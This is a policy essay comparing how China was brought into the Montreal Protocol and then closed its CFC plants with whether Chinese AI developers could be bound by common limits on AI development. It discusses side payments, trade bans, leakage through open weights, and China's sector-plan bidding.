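# Chinese AI developers and Chinese CFC producers: could late entrants be brought under common limits?

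## The first CFC producers, the leading AI firms and the problem of entrants

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are industrial chemicals, once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, that destroy the ozone layer. In the 1980s a few companies, mostly Western, made most of them. China was a small but fast-growing producer and did not at first join the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limits the production and use of such chemicals. China joined in 1991, after richer countries had agreed to help with the cost, and later closed its CFC plants.

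The artificial intelligence (AI) industry in 2026 has a roughly similar structure. Three American companies lead, and many Chinese developers follow close behind. Some people want limits on how companies develop or release AI, but limits that bind only the American companies may achieve little, for reasons the ozone negotiators knew well. China's path into the ozone treaty is therefore worth comparing with the position of its AI companies today.

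### CFCs and the companies that made them

General Motors found in 1929 that CFCs carry heat well, which made them good refrigerants. They were also cheap, non-toxic, non-flammable and chemically stable, and manufacturers kept finding new uses for them. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) lists spray-can propellants, foam blowing, refrigeration, air conditioning, dry cleaning, and the cleaning of metal and electronic parts. In the United States alone, goods and services that involved CFCs were worth about $28 billion a year in 1987.

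CFCs damage the ozone layer because they are so stable. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs do not break down in the lower air or wash out with rain, but drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees their chlorine. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation, and with less of it people get more skin cancer and cataracts and crops grow less well. A tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it is released, so a country that gave them up entirely would still lose ozone because of other countries' emissions.

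There were fewer than half a dozen major CFC producers, and the largest was DuPont, an American chemical company that in the mid-1970s had more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). Its European rivals included ICI in Britain, Atochem in France and Hoechst in Germany. These firms were close to their governments. Richard Benedick, who had been the chief American negotiator, recalls in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) coming across an official European negotiating instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead. Even with the smaller producers included, the list was short. Thirteen firms from around the world founded the industry's joint programmes for testing substitutes (Falkner 2005, *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*).

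For the two commonest types, CFC-11 and CFC-12, McDonald (1989), in *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances*, gives the output of companies that reported to the American industry association, in thousands of tonnes:

| Where made | 1986 | 1987 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Economic Community | 372 | 376 | 1.1% |
| United States | 238 | 242 | 1.7% |
| Elsewhere | 139 | 189 | 36.0% |
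| Total | 749 | 807 | 7.7% |

Western Europe and the United States thus made about four-fifths of the reported output in 1986. Their true share was somewhat lower, because the Soviet Union and China did not report. There was no usable figure for China. UNEP (1982), a set of world estimates circulated by the United Nations Environment Programme, omits the country, although the compilers knew that it made both chemicals. The jump in the "elsewhere" row suggests that growth was concentrated there, but it covers only one year, and McDonald warns that figures for individual countries were uneven.

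In 1986, China used 46,600 tonnes of CFCs and halons (related chemicals for fighting fires), about an eighth of the 364,000 tonnes used in the United States. By 1994 Chinese use had nearly doubled, to 90,900 tonnes, while the European Union had cut its own by 88 percent. These OECD figures weight each chemical by the harm it does to ozone.

### The Montreal Protocol in outline

Governments agreed the Protocol in September 1987, and it took effect at the start of 1989. It required rich countries to cut their production and consumption of the main CFCs to half of 1986 levels by 1998, a target that later meetings tightened to a near-complete phase-out by the end of 1995. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person could delay each step by ten years. Members had to stop importing those chemicals from countries outside the treaty from 1990, and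 stop exporting to those countries from 1993.

The treaty has since grown to cover many more chemicals, and "ozone-depleting substances" is the collective name for everything on its lists.

The ten-year delay left China a lot of room to increase its CFC consumption. A country using the delay had to stay under 0.3 kilograms per person a year, a limit that UNEP's *The London Amendment* (1990) kept in place. For a country of more than a billion people, that came to over 300,000 tonnes a year. China could have joined and, until the delay ran out, consumed more than six times as much as in 1986 without breaking any rule. The other members therefore needed China both to sign and to want to act before then.

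The trade ban also covered some finished goods that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. It exempted any non-member that could show it was keeping to the treaty's limits, so a government could end the penalty at any time by signing or by demonstrating compliance.

### How an entrant undoes an agreement

An entrant is a producer that starts or grows outside the group that first dominated a technology. Chinese CFC factories were entrants in the 1980s, and Chinese AI developers are entrants now. An entrant's jurisdiction matters for an agreement, rather than its age, because a new American firm would fall under American law the day it opened, while a Chinese firm does not.

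Scott Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* treats problems like ozone depletion as versions of the prisoners' dilemma, in which each party does best by holding back while the others act, so all end up worse off than if everyone had acted. A country that benefits from others' cuts without making its own is a free rider. No court can make countries keep a bargain the way a domestic court can make people keep one, so a treaty has to give each government its own reasons to join and stay.

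Entrants make common limits harder to sustain through what Barrett calls trade leakage. If treaty members cut CFC production, factories outside the treaty expand to supply customers who still want refrigerators, offsetting part of the cut. The members' companies lose business, and their citizens get less protection than the treaty was meant to provide. Each member government then has less reason to stay in the treaty, and if one leaves, the others have even less.

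The United States, the largest CFC producer, had already tried acting mostly alone, but its restraint lowered world output for only a few years. It banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and only a handful of other countries followed in whole or in part. Reported world output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 fell from a peak of about 813,000 tonnes in 1974 to under 600,000 in 1982. By 1987 it was back to 806,000, which McDonald attributes mainly to growth in other countries and other uses. American manufacturers lost an estimated 20 percent of the global market, according to Maxwell and Briscoe. Not all of this was strictly leakage, since the American market had shrunk and demand for car air conditioning and foam was rising everywhere.

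Negotiators worried more about China's home market than about its exports of CFCs. The chemicals were expensive to ship relative to their price, so producers built plants near their customers. China and India together had nearly 40 percent of the world's people, and many millions of them would soon be able to afford a refrigerator. The OECD study concludes that growth on that scale would have made the rich countries' cuts insignificant.

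Incumbent companies also had a commercial worry. DuPont came to support international limits in 1986. The substitutes it hoped to sell were expected to cost five to ten times as much as CFC-11 and CFC-12, and few customers would pay that while the old products were still on sale.

The trade ban was meant to prevent leakage. Threats of sanctions are hard to believe because sanctions usually hurt the country that imposes them. Barrett argues that leakage made this threat believable, because a member that had closed its own plants had every reason to keep out goods from plants elsewhere. He adds that an effective sanction never has to be used. South Korea comes close to being an example. It was an entrant whose factories met 36 percent of its demand for ozone-depleting substances in 1989 and 52 percent in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. But it also exported $13.5 billion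 worth of electronics in 1989, and the treaty raised the possibility of a ban on products made with CFCs, even if the products contained none. Korea joined in 1992, and the next year the members dropped the idea of such a ban as impractical. Korea had other reasons to sign, including money, technology and the ten-year delay, and according to the OECD study, no one can separate their effects.

Money was the other inducement. A side payment is money, technology or access given to a state so that joining an agreement leaves it better off than staying out. The ozone treaty provides side payments through the Multilateral Fund, created in 1990, in which richer members pay the extra costs of compliance for developing countries. China and India had made clear they would not join without adequate help.

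Barrett is more cautious about side payments than the treaty's reputation might suggest. They can spread the gains from an agreement so that every country benefits, but they cannot hold it together if nothing deters countries from leaving, and they create the new problem of getting rich countries to pay. In his account, the payments and the trade ban depended on each other, because the ban gave poor countries a reason to sign and the payments made it fair to threaten them with the ban.

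### The leading AI firms

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer adjusts by training it on data. A frontier model is among the most generally capable of its time. Training and running one takes a great deal of compute (processing capacity), most of it in specialised chips.

As of December 2026, the leading American AI firms are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). The writer Mehran Gul describes the frontier as largely a contest among these three in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026). Other American companies, including xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, build models too.

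There are more developers on the Chinese side. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University. Much larger companies also maintain their own model families: Alibaba (the online retailer, whose models are called Qwen), ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. Gul also names iFlytek, SenseTime, StepFun, Baichuan and MiniMax, along with the phone maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan, and estimates that dozens of Chinese companies have competitive models. Observers disagree about how far they trail the American companies, usually over whether the gap is weeks or months.

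A commenter on Tom Dlal's page at the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, likens AI to the CFC industry because only a handful of labs have frontier models, all of them in one country. That is fair for the top three labs. But as a guide to whether an agreement would hold, the comparison has the same weakness as the 1986 CFC production figures, which also showed a small group of incumbents. Those figures were accurate enough about who made CFCs that year but were a poor guide to who would make them ten years later.

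The American leaders mostly keep their models closed, so customers use them through the company's own service. Many Chinese developers release open weights, publishing the trained parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. This makes possible a form of leakage that did not exist with chemicals. If American companies agreed to hold back models above some level of ability and a Chinese company published one, users everywhere could have it within hours. Customs would have no shipment to stop, and the developer could not recall the copies.

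The two cases also differ on trade. A country could escape the ozone treaty's trade ban by joining the treaty. The United States already restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China through export controls, which are government rules that forbid or license the sale of goods to named countries or firms. But it did not design these controls as a penalty for staying out of an AI agreement, and there is no such agreement for China to sign. The controls also become less effective as Chinese chips improve. Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model, released in June 2026, without any hardware from Nvidia, the leading American chip designer.

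The harms from AI are harder to define than those from CFCs. The ozone negotiators acted before they had proof. Benedick points out that, when they were bargaining, thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes. But they knew which substances they suspected and could measure them in tonnes. People who worry about AI have several dangers in mind, from help with cyberattacks to systems that escape human control, and have no agreed unit for measuring any of them. DuPont could also expect to sell substitutes once CFCs were gone, whereas an AI company told to stop at a given level of ability has no obvious replacement product. Its government may also regard that ability as a source of national power.

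Common limits, meaning restrictions on developing or releasing AI that would bind both American and Chinese developers, would have to work despite these differences. When China joined the ozone treaty, it was a poor country with a growing home market. It wanted money and technology, and it faced a trade penalty that it could end by signing. Which of these conditions also apply to Chinese AI labs?

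## How China came to join the ozone treaty, 1986 to 1991

China first took part in negotiating the Montreal Protocol in May 1986, as an observer, and joined the treaty in June 1991. In between, its ministries argued over whether to join and then agreed on conditions for joining, which its diplomats helped get written into the treaty. Zhao and Ortolano (2003), in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, reconstructed the domestic side of this history largely from interviews with Chinese officials.

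### The ministries' debate

Scientists were the first in China to raise the issue. In 1984, Tang Xiaoyan, a professor at Peking University, began studying ozone depletion and how much China might add to it. The work attracted national attention, and Song Jian, the head of the State Science and Technology Commission, responded by sending observers to a UNEP working group in Rome. China's interest was still slight. UNEP offered to help pay for developing countries to attend its workshops in this period, but China and India sent hardly anyone, according to *中国の初期環境外交と地球環境問題をめぐる国際交渉* (Otsuka 2021), a Japanese study of China's early environmental diplomacy.

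The ministries took sides largely according to the factories they supervised. The Ministry of Chemical Industry was wary of joining because most of China's CFC plants were new, and some would have to close if their customers switched to imported substitutes. The State Planning Commission opposed joining outright because it thought China lacked the money and technology to replace CFCs, and that trying would slow economic growth. The Ministry of Light Industry supported joining because the refrigerator makers it supervised would lose export markets under the trade ban if China stayed out. It told the planners that giving up CFCs would do little economic harm as long as substitutes were available.

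In 1987 the State Council, China's cabinet, asked the National Environmental Protection Agency (NEPA) to coordinate a review of the costs and benefits of signing the ozone treaty. The ministries focused mostly on trade. Some officials also felt that China had a duty to cut its CFC production, and thought it could lead other developing countries in asking for help, since the 1987 treaty made no specific provision for money or technology. The ministries eventually agreed that China would not sign until the treaty guaranteed both.

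Both sides could accept this compromise. The planners had objected mainly to the expense, which outside money would cover, and the Ministry of Light Industry got a way for China to join the treaty. The compromise also made China's refusal conditional from early on, and other governments could find out what would persuade it to join.

### China's leverage

China's bargaining power came mainly from how much its CFC production could grow, because its use at the time was small compared with that of the treaty's members. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, told members in 1990 that they already accounted for over 90 percent of the production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals. But China was the largest producer and consumer in the developing world, and it was building more capacity. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*,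 cites Sell's earlier count of twelve CFC factories in China in 1989, against four in India. Pfluger also cites a projection that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil could double the 1986 baseline for CFC production even if all four kept to the treaty's rules for developing countries.

One weakness of China's threat to make more ozone-depleting chemicals was that carrying it out would hurt China too. Before China joined the treaty, a spokesman for its environment agency said that the Chinese, as a fifth of the world's population, would suffer most if the ozone layer broke down. He added that the pull of modernisation was so strong that China would go on making the chemicals anyway, which may have been true.

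China also depended on imports, which made up 40 percent of the CFCs it used in 1991 because its factories could not keep up with demand at home. Under the trade ban, treaty members were due to stop selling it CFCs in 1993, and they had also promised to discourage exports of the technology for making them. China could probably still have expanded on its own, but it would have had to replace those imports first.

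### How members came to create the fund

Otsuka, who worked from the Chinese delegations' own reports, found that the delegates called for an international fund at a conference in London in March 1989 and put the proposal in writing at Helsinki in May. They argued that countries that emitted more should cut more, and that developing countries should get substitute technology free. Pfluger places the fund proposal at a different meeting from Zhao and Ortolano, but both accounts are right because China raised it at both meetings.

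China attended the first formal meeting of the treaty's members, in Helsinki, as an observer. Several delegations supported the general idea of a fund, and the members set up a working group on how to finance help for developing countries. They also added China to the list of developing countries, according to UNEP's *Report Of The Parties To The Montreal Protocol* (1989). That made China eligible for the ten-year delay and later for payments.

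The Chinese delegates went home and recommended joining as soon as possible. They wrote that staying outside the treaty for long would put China at a serious disadvantage, and that pushing too hard for looser rules could lose it the world's sympathy. They assumed that members would accept one reservation, which was that China could hardly meet the targets without suitable substitutes, and they believed Tolba was open to this.

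In August the working group met in Nairobi, and China and India attended. Its members agreed that only countries inside the treaty should get money, although one delegation worried that this would discourage outsiders who wanted to give up CFCs. According to UNEP's *Final Report* (1989), the payments would compensate developing countries for the extra cost of switching and give them an incentive to join. The delegates listed costs that the payments might cover, including patents, new equipment, retraining and the money invested in plants that would have to close. They did not settle who would run the fund. Some wanted a new trust fund with legally binding contributions, while others preferred to use existing aid channels.

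China took a less demanding step that September, when it joined the Vienna Convention, the 1985 agreement under which governments had negotiated the Protocol. The convention provides for research and cooperation but requires no cuts. *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1989), an entry in the United Nations' treaty series, records that China deposited its papers on 11 September, although Otsuka says China joined in October.

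In June 1990 the White House chief of staff, John Sununu, announced a proposal to meet developing countries' needs, which he said dealt with American concerns about how the fund would be managed and about setting a precedent for other aid. Tolba had been hoping to set a precedent. He had told the Nairobi meeting that the ozone arrangements would probably become the blueprint for controlling greenhouse gases.

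### The London Amendment and China's accession

Members met in London from 27 to 29 June 1990 and agreed the London Amendment, which added the fund to the treaty. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) sets out the terms. The fund would start with $160 million for three years, and members could add up to $80 million as more countries joined. The United States would pay a quarter. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, offered at least $9 million, and up to $15 million if other major consumers joined. Developing countries got half the seats on the committee that would run the fund, and no decision could pass without a majority of them.

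The promise on technology was weaker, committing members only to take "every practicable step" to transfer substitutes on fair and favourable terms. Chris Patten, the British minister who chaired the meeting, told Parliament that governments could not simply guarantee this because they did not own the technology (Hansard, 1990). Developing countries got a safeguard instead. If one could not meet its targets because money or technology had not arrived, it could notify the other members, who would then have to consider the matter. Nobody could start non-compliance proceedings against it until they had done so.

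China deposited its instrument of accession, the document that makes a country a member, on 14 June 1991, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1991). India had not yet joined. The State Council of China also gives 1991 as the year China joined. Pfluger writes that China signed in June 1990 and India the day after, but UNEP's report of the London meeting records that both countries attended as non-members and that their delegates promised only to recommend the new text to their governments. Pfluger may have mistaken those promises for signatures, and Otsuka makes the same error about China in one passage.

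The missing year affects how much of China's decision the money can explain. By June 1991, after six months of operation, the fund had received only $12.7 million, and just two members had ratified the amendment that would make it permanent. China therefore joined on a promise that the richer members had barely begun to keep. They responded within a week of its accession by raising the fund's three-year total from $160 million to $200 million. An international team had estimated in 1990 that the first three years of phasing out the chemicals would cost China about $42 million, close to the $40 million increase.

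### A worked example of a side payment

Barrett's theory of side payments helps explain why China refused to join the ozone treaty in 1987 but joined later. Suppose, using invented numbers, that joining costs China 10 in new equipment and more expensive chemicals, while better protection from ultraviolet light is worth 4 to it. Staying out costs it 3 in lost trade.

| | With the trade ban | Without the trade ban |
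|---|---|---|
| China joins, unpaid | 4 − 10 = −6 | 4 − 10 = −6 |
| China stays out | −3 | 0 |
| Payment needed | more than 3 | more than 6 |

With the trade ban, China loses 6 by joining and 3 by staying out, so it refuses to join. If the other members pay it 4, it loses only 2 by joining, so it accepts. Any payment above 3 would be enough. Without the ban, China loses nothing by staying out, so the payment would have to be more than 6. The ban alone could have brought China in only if the lost trade had been worth more than 6.

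The other members will pay for China's cuts only if the cuts are worth more to them than the price. Pfluger, following Barrett, adds that side payments help only when countries' positions differ enough. The rich members cared a good deal about ozone and could afford to pay, while China cared more about growth. If every country had been in China's position, each would have waited for others to pay.

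Technology can have the same effect as payment. If access to cheap substitutes cut the cost of joining from 10 to 6, China's loss from joining would be only 2, and it would join without being paid.

### Whether China joined for the money

Zhao and Ortolano conclude that the fund played a key role in getting China to ratify. Zhao (2002), in *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol*, calls access to it "a major impetus". The two findings are not really independent, since Zhao is an author of both. Many of the officials Zhao interviewed worked at NEPA, which by then was handling the fund's money and had reason to think it important. But the order of events supports the conclusion. The ministries made help a condition of joining in 1987, and China stayed out until the members agreed to provide it, then joined within a year.

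According to Otsuka, however, the delegates recommended joining in May 1989, more than a year before the fund existed, partly because of the harm of staying outside. They seem to have expected China to want membership eventually, and to have seen the fund as a way to get better terms. But their government did not act on the advice until it had those terms.

The trade ban probably contributed a good deal to China's decision to join. It was what the ministries discussed most in 1987, and it was the Ministry of Light Industry's main reason for wanting to join. The ban had been in the treaty since 1987 and China had stayed out, which fits the example, where a penalty of 3 is too small by itself. But the ban was getting tighter. A few days after China deposited its papers, the members adopted the list of products containing CFCs that they would refuse to buy from outsiders, and the cut-off of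 CFC supplies was less than two years away. Because the money and the tightening of the ban arrived together, we cannot tell from the dates how China would have responded to either one alone.

Some developing countries joined before the fund existed, which suggests that it was not necessary everywhere. Mexico, Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria were already members in May 1989, when a fund was only an idea, and Malaysia joined that November. None of them had anything like China's capacity to expand, so they could not have demanded as much in return for joining.

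It is harder to say how much technology transfer added. The Chinese had asked for it from the start, and the Ministry of Chemical Industry feared that without the technology China would depend on imported substitutes. They got a promise of best efforts. The safeguard may have been worth more to them, because it let China join with little risk of being blamed for missing targets it lacked the means to meet. China had no cuts to make for years in any case. After the London meeting it said it would move to new technology rather than use the ten-year delay, but its use of CFCs and halons kept rising through the early 1990s.

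China's image abroad mattered more after soldiers killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in Beijing on 4 June 1989 and Western governments imposed sanctions. Otsuka cites a Chinese account that credits environmental diplomacy with helping the country break through those sanctions. This may explain why, while the talks over money were stuck, the Chinese delegation in London called its own press conference to announce that China wanted to join. It does not explain China's terms, because the ministries had set their condition in 1987 and the delegates had proposed a fund in March 1989.

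NEPA's ambitions are the weakest of the proposed reasons for joining. Several stronger ministries wanted to run the ozone programme and said that NEPA had little experience of managing projects. When the State Council chose NEPA anyway, the agency had a strong reason to make the programme succeed, and it gained staff, equipment and influence over how China spent the fund's money. Pfluger counts this among China's reasons for joining. Zhao and Ortolano use it mainly to explain why China worked to comply afterwards, which seems the better reading because NEPA could not overrule the planners in the late 1980s.

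### The comparison with India

India wanted much the same things as China, lobbied alongside it for the fund, and received the same offer, but took longer to accept. Its delegate in London said that the original treaty had discriminated against developing countries and that the new text met many of India's concerns. But according to Otsuka, the Indian side had been rigid on questions of principle during the talks over money, while the Chinese were looking for a way to settle.

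Pfluger attributes the difference to conditions inside the two countries. China had been opening its economy since the late 1970s, and some of its refrigerator makers had customers abroad. India had only begun to open up, and two-thirds of the businesses that used ozone-depleting chemicals were small or informal. The government did not know how to find them all, let alone regulate them. Many were barely profitable and expected a phase-out to bankrupt them. India's environment ministry thought the job would be costly, difficult and unpopular, and its scientists preferred to work on local pollution.

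India was also more suspicious of the money itself. Some Indians saw the treaty as "green imperialism", a way for rich countries to pass the blame from companies such as DuPont to millions of poor users. The government feared that India would depend on foreign companies for the chemicals that replaced CFCs, and then for whatever replaced those. India pressed for outright transfer of the technology, which Western manufacturers resisted to protect their patents.

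India joined anyway, and Pfluger thinks the payments, the technology and the threat of sanctions outweighed everything else. If so, the comparison suggests that image and agency ambition were not necessary reasons for joining, because India lacked both. Those motives may still have made China quicker and easier to deal with. India's slower decision also fits the idea that the trade ban mattered to China, since India exported few of the goods the ban covered. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two countries differed in many ways at once.

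### Why Pfluger thinks the bargain will not recur

Pfluger argues more broadly that the ozone bargain depended on conditions that other problems are unlikely to share. Members had to find a payment large enough to attract China and India but small enough for the donors to accept, and combine it with a trade threat that the two countries took seriously. The bargain could have failed if the fund had cost too much or if there had been no technology to hand over. If the threat had been too heavy relative to the payment, or if the payments had gone unfairly to some countries and not others, some governments would have stayed out and enjoyed the benefits anyway.

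The economic stakes were also fairly low. Industry replaced one group of chemicals with another, and people did not care which chemicals their refrigerators used as long as the refrigerators worked. Every country eventually had to reach zero, so negotiators did not have to divide up a permanent allowance. The science had also become hard to dispute by the time China joined. Pfluger, writing in 2010, was thinking mainly of greenhouse gases, for which he saw no clear substitute for the fund. The same conditions can also help us judge proposals to trade AI chips or money for limits on AI.

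Pfluger's mistakes about dates only slightly weaken this argument. The claim that the bargain is unlikely to recur is harder to establish, because it rests on one success and a contrast with climate change, and it is more useful as a list of things to check.

China's later conduct supports at least the point about substitutes. In 1992 the members extended the treaty to methyl bromide, a pesticide that Chinese farmers used widely and for which China had no commercially viable replacement. The environment agency wanted to ratify the change, but the Ministry of Agriculture and the state tobacco monopoly opposed it. China had still not ratified it when Zhao and Ortolano wrote, more than a decade after joining the treaty, even though this made it ineligible for further money to test alternatives to the pesticide.

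## How China closed its CFC plants, 1991 to 2007

China kept increasing its production of ozone-depleting substances for several years after it joined the treaty, as the treaty allowed. The treaty's first limit on developing countries was a freeze at their average level of 1995 to 1997, which began in 1999 for CFCs and 2002 for halons. But China missed the targets it had set for itself by a wide margin.

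These targets were in China's country programme, a national plan that the Multilateral Fund requires from any developing country seeking money. The environment agency, NEPA, began drafting the plan in 1991 under pressure from ministries and companies that hoped for grants. The State Council and the Fund's executive committee approved it in early 1993. According to Zhao and Ortolano, China's production of ozone-depleting substances in 1996 was 94 percent above the plan's target, and its consumption was 65 percent above.

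By then China was the world's largest producer and consumer of these chemicals, partly because rich countries stopped making the main halons in 1994 and CFCs in 1996. Chinese demand was also rising quickly, and refrigerators, foam and fire-fighting equipment were among the country's fastest-growing industries. In 1997 China accounted for 34 percent of world production and 30 percent of world consumption. World Bank (2014), a summary of the bank's ozone work in China, puts Chinese output at about 95,800 tonnes by that time.

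Chinese factories had also caught up with demand at home. Imports fell from 40 percent of the CFCs China used in 1991 to 5 percent in 1997, and exports of CFCs and halons, mostly to South-East Asia, grew once the rich countries had stopped production. This resembled the leakage that negotiators had feared in the 1980s, but it came from a country inside the treaty, where the trade ban did not apply.

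### Why the early system failed

At first the Fund paid for one project at a time. A company that wanted to give up CFCs wrote a proposal, sent it to its ministry or to NEPA's project office, then waited for the Fund's approval. Few companies knew how to write a proposal that met the Fund's rules. The project office, which NEPA set up in 1992, was too new to the work to help them much. A World Bank official whom Zhao interviewed put NEPA's inexperience at the top of a list of obstacles.

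The main problem was that each grant affected only the company that received it, and better paperwork would not have solved that. If one foam maker switched to another chemical, its competitors could still use more CFCs. The World Bank tried putting many companies under one "umbrella" project in the mid-1990s, but found this slow and expensive, and umbrella projects still gave nobody control over the national total. More than 1,000 small foam makers got no money, and many of them had never heard of the Fund or of the need to cut CFCs. The foam industry's CFC consumption kept rising until 1997.

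Regulation did little to fill the gap. NEPA and other agencies had issued about 30 policies and rules by 1997, but most were circulars, which rank lowest among Chinese laws and regulations. They were vague and generally came with no penalties and no budget for enforcement. Most applied only to new factories. NEPA had a stronger tool against new factories, because Chinese law already required an environmental assessment before anyone built or expanded an industrial plant. But in a 1995 notice, it told officials to simplify these assessments so that projects to replace CFCs would go faster, rather than use them to block new CFC production.

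The local environmental protection bureaus, which normally enforced environmental rules, were not involved either. NEPA left them out until 1997, saying that this kept procedures simple, but some bureaus suspected that it wanted to keep control of the Fund's money. Some learned of a project only when they were asked to certify the finished plant. One bureau refused, which held the plant up for six months. The plant's manager believed that the bureau was making trouble because nobody had consulted it earlier.

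NEPA therefore had to rely on the industrial ministries for its figures, which were often late and often wrong. The ministries also had a reason to overstate their industries' CFC use, because higher consumption made them eligible for more money. If they did, China's overshoot in 1996 was smaller than it looked. The inflated figures would also have raised the ceiling for the 1999 freeze, which was based on the average for 1995 to 1997.

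In 1997 NEPA brought in the local bureaus to collect data and inspect factories, which let it check the ministries' numbers against a separate source. The next year the agency became a full ministry and took the name State Environmental Protection Administration (SEPA). By 1999 its ozone project office had more than 40 staff, half of them temporary, while SEPA as a whole employed about 200.

### The sector plan

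The larger change began in 1995, when the Fund's secretariat proposed financing whole sectors, such as all of a country's halon makers or all of its CFC producers. China was interested at once. SEPA's predecessor expected sector funding to cost less per tonne cut, and this approach would let the agency decide which companies got the money.

A sector agreement also offered some protection against donors losing interest, because it committed the Fund to a total and a schedule, though it could not force anyone to pay. Chinese officials had worried about donors losing interest since at least the end of 1994, when the Fund was nearly $10 million short of what it needed for eligible projects. They had some reason to worry. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee to the Eleventh Meeting of the Parties* (1999) shows that members still owed $124 million, about an eighth of the $983 million they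 had pledged for 1991 to 1998.

A sector plan works in four steps:

1. The country and the Fund agree on one sum for the whole sector and on a limit for each year, falling to zero.
2. The Fund pays in yearly instalments, and it can withhold money if the country misses its limit.
3. The government divides each year's limit among the factories as production quotas. A factory can sell its quota to another producer or to the government.
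4. The government uses the year's instalment to pay factories to close production lines, and chooses them by asking for bids.

China needed both quotas and payments. If the government had paid some factories to close without limiting the rest, production would have shifted to the others. Quotas alone would have limited the total, but the companies that lost business would have had more reason to resist or cheat.

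The plan also shifted the risk of failure from the Fund to China. Under the old grants, the Fund paid to convert a factory regardless of the country's total. Under a sector plan, a company that had never applied for a grant could cost China its next instalment by producing too much, so the agency had a reason to watch every producer.

### How the bidding worked

China first used the sector plan for halons, in 1998. Each year, halon factories could offer to close all or part of a production line at a price per kilogram, adjusted for the damage the chemical does to ozone. Halon 1211, for example, counts as three times as harmful as CFC-11. SEPA accepted the cheapest offers first until the year's money ran out, and paid each winning factory the price it had asked for.

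Suppose that three plants make the same chemical and the agency has 27 million yuan to spend. These numbers are invented.

| Plant | Yearly output it offers to close | Price asked per kg | Total cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 tonnes | 6 yuan | 12 million yuan | Accepted |
| B | 1,500 tonnes | 10 yuan | 15 million yuan | Accepted |
| C | 2,500 tonnes | 14 yuan | 35 million yuan | Not accepted |

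The agency spends its whole budget of 27 million yuan on A and B, which ends 3,500 tonnes of yearly production. If it had started with C, perhaps because C's proposal arrived first, the same money would have ended only about 1,930 tonnes. C stays open for now, but its quota will shrink, so it may have less to sell if it waits.

Bidding also discourages plants from exaggerating their costs. Plant A could have asked for 9 yuan and still come first, but it did not know what Plant B would ask. If it had asked for 15 yuan, the money would have run out before its turn. This pressure is weaker when there are few bidders, since they can guess each other's costs or agree on prices in advance.

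The early results were good. The halon and CFC projects under the new system finished on time, whereas projects under the old one had usually run late. By 1999, halon production and consumption were both about 44 percent below their 1995–97 average, three years before the halon freeze was due. CFC consumption was about 17 percent below its ceiling, but CFC production was only slightly below the limit set by the 1999 freeze.

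Zhao and Ortolano report that quotas and bidding explain much of this fall. Zhao (2005) concludes in *Implementing international environmental treaties in developing countries* that sector funding changed the behavior of government and industry far more than the earlier grants did. That seems right, although the evidence cannot fully separate the effects of the new funding from those of the other reforms. The local bureaus had started inspecting factories only a year or so earlier, and better inspection would have helped under any system of payment.

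### The 1999 agreement to close the CFC plants

China's CFC output peaked at about 55,000 tonnes in 1998, the year before the freeze. In March 1999 the Fund's executive committee agreed to pay China $150 million over ten years to cut its CFC production in stages and close all its capacity. A subgroup that included China, India and the United States had worked out the terms. The committee approved $21.8 million that year for the first two instalments. In November it approved a similar agreement with India, for $82 million.

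The price was low: spread over peak output, $150 million comes to less than $3 for each kilogram of yearly production, paid once. The money covered only the producers, and the industries that used CFCs had separate plans. The World Bank managed the agreement as part of a larger project that ran from 1997 to 2013 and eventually covered ten sectors, including foam, commercial refrigeration and car air conditioning. The Fund's grants for the whole project came to $440 million. The World Bank's database entry for the project, *CN ODS IV PHASE OUT PRJ*, lists $350 million, probably because the bank added sectors after approving the project in November 1997.

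TEAP (2019), a study by the treaty's technical advisers, describes the usual terms of agreements to close production. Independent auditors check each year's output. When a line closes, the agency that manages the project must confirm that the owner has dismantled the reactor, distillation towers, storage tanks and control equipment, so that nobody can use them again. The country also agrees not to ask the Fund for more money for the same closures.

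These checks suited an industry with a fairly small number of known plants. *China*, a short news item from the International Institute of Refrigeration, reports that 37 Chinese companies made CFCs and that their output fell from 45,000 tonnes in 1999 to nearly 30,000 tonnes a few years later. An inspector could visit every plant and count its tanks, whereas registering AI services in China mostly requires judging how software behaves.

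### The closures of July 2007

The treaty gave China until 2010 to end production and consumption of CFCs and halons. In September 2005, at an event in Shenzhen, China promised to do so by 1 July 2007, two and a half years early (Chen, 2005, *Shenzhen leads way in phasing out of ODS*). Officials had long believed that an early phase-out would cost less in the end, and their worry that donors would lose interest gave them another reason to move early.

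In June 2007 SEPA ordered companies to demolish their CFC equipment by 15 August, according to Mongabay's *China to ban ozone-depleting CFCs* (2007). On 30 June the last six producers, two in Jiangsu province and four in Zhejiang, signed an agreement with SEPA in Changshu to stop production. Officials from the World Bank, the Fund, UNEP and the US Environmental Protection Agency watched them sign. China Daily (2007) adds that eight industries that used or made CFCs and halons had banned both by the end of June.

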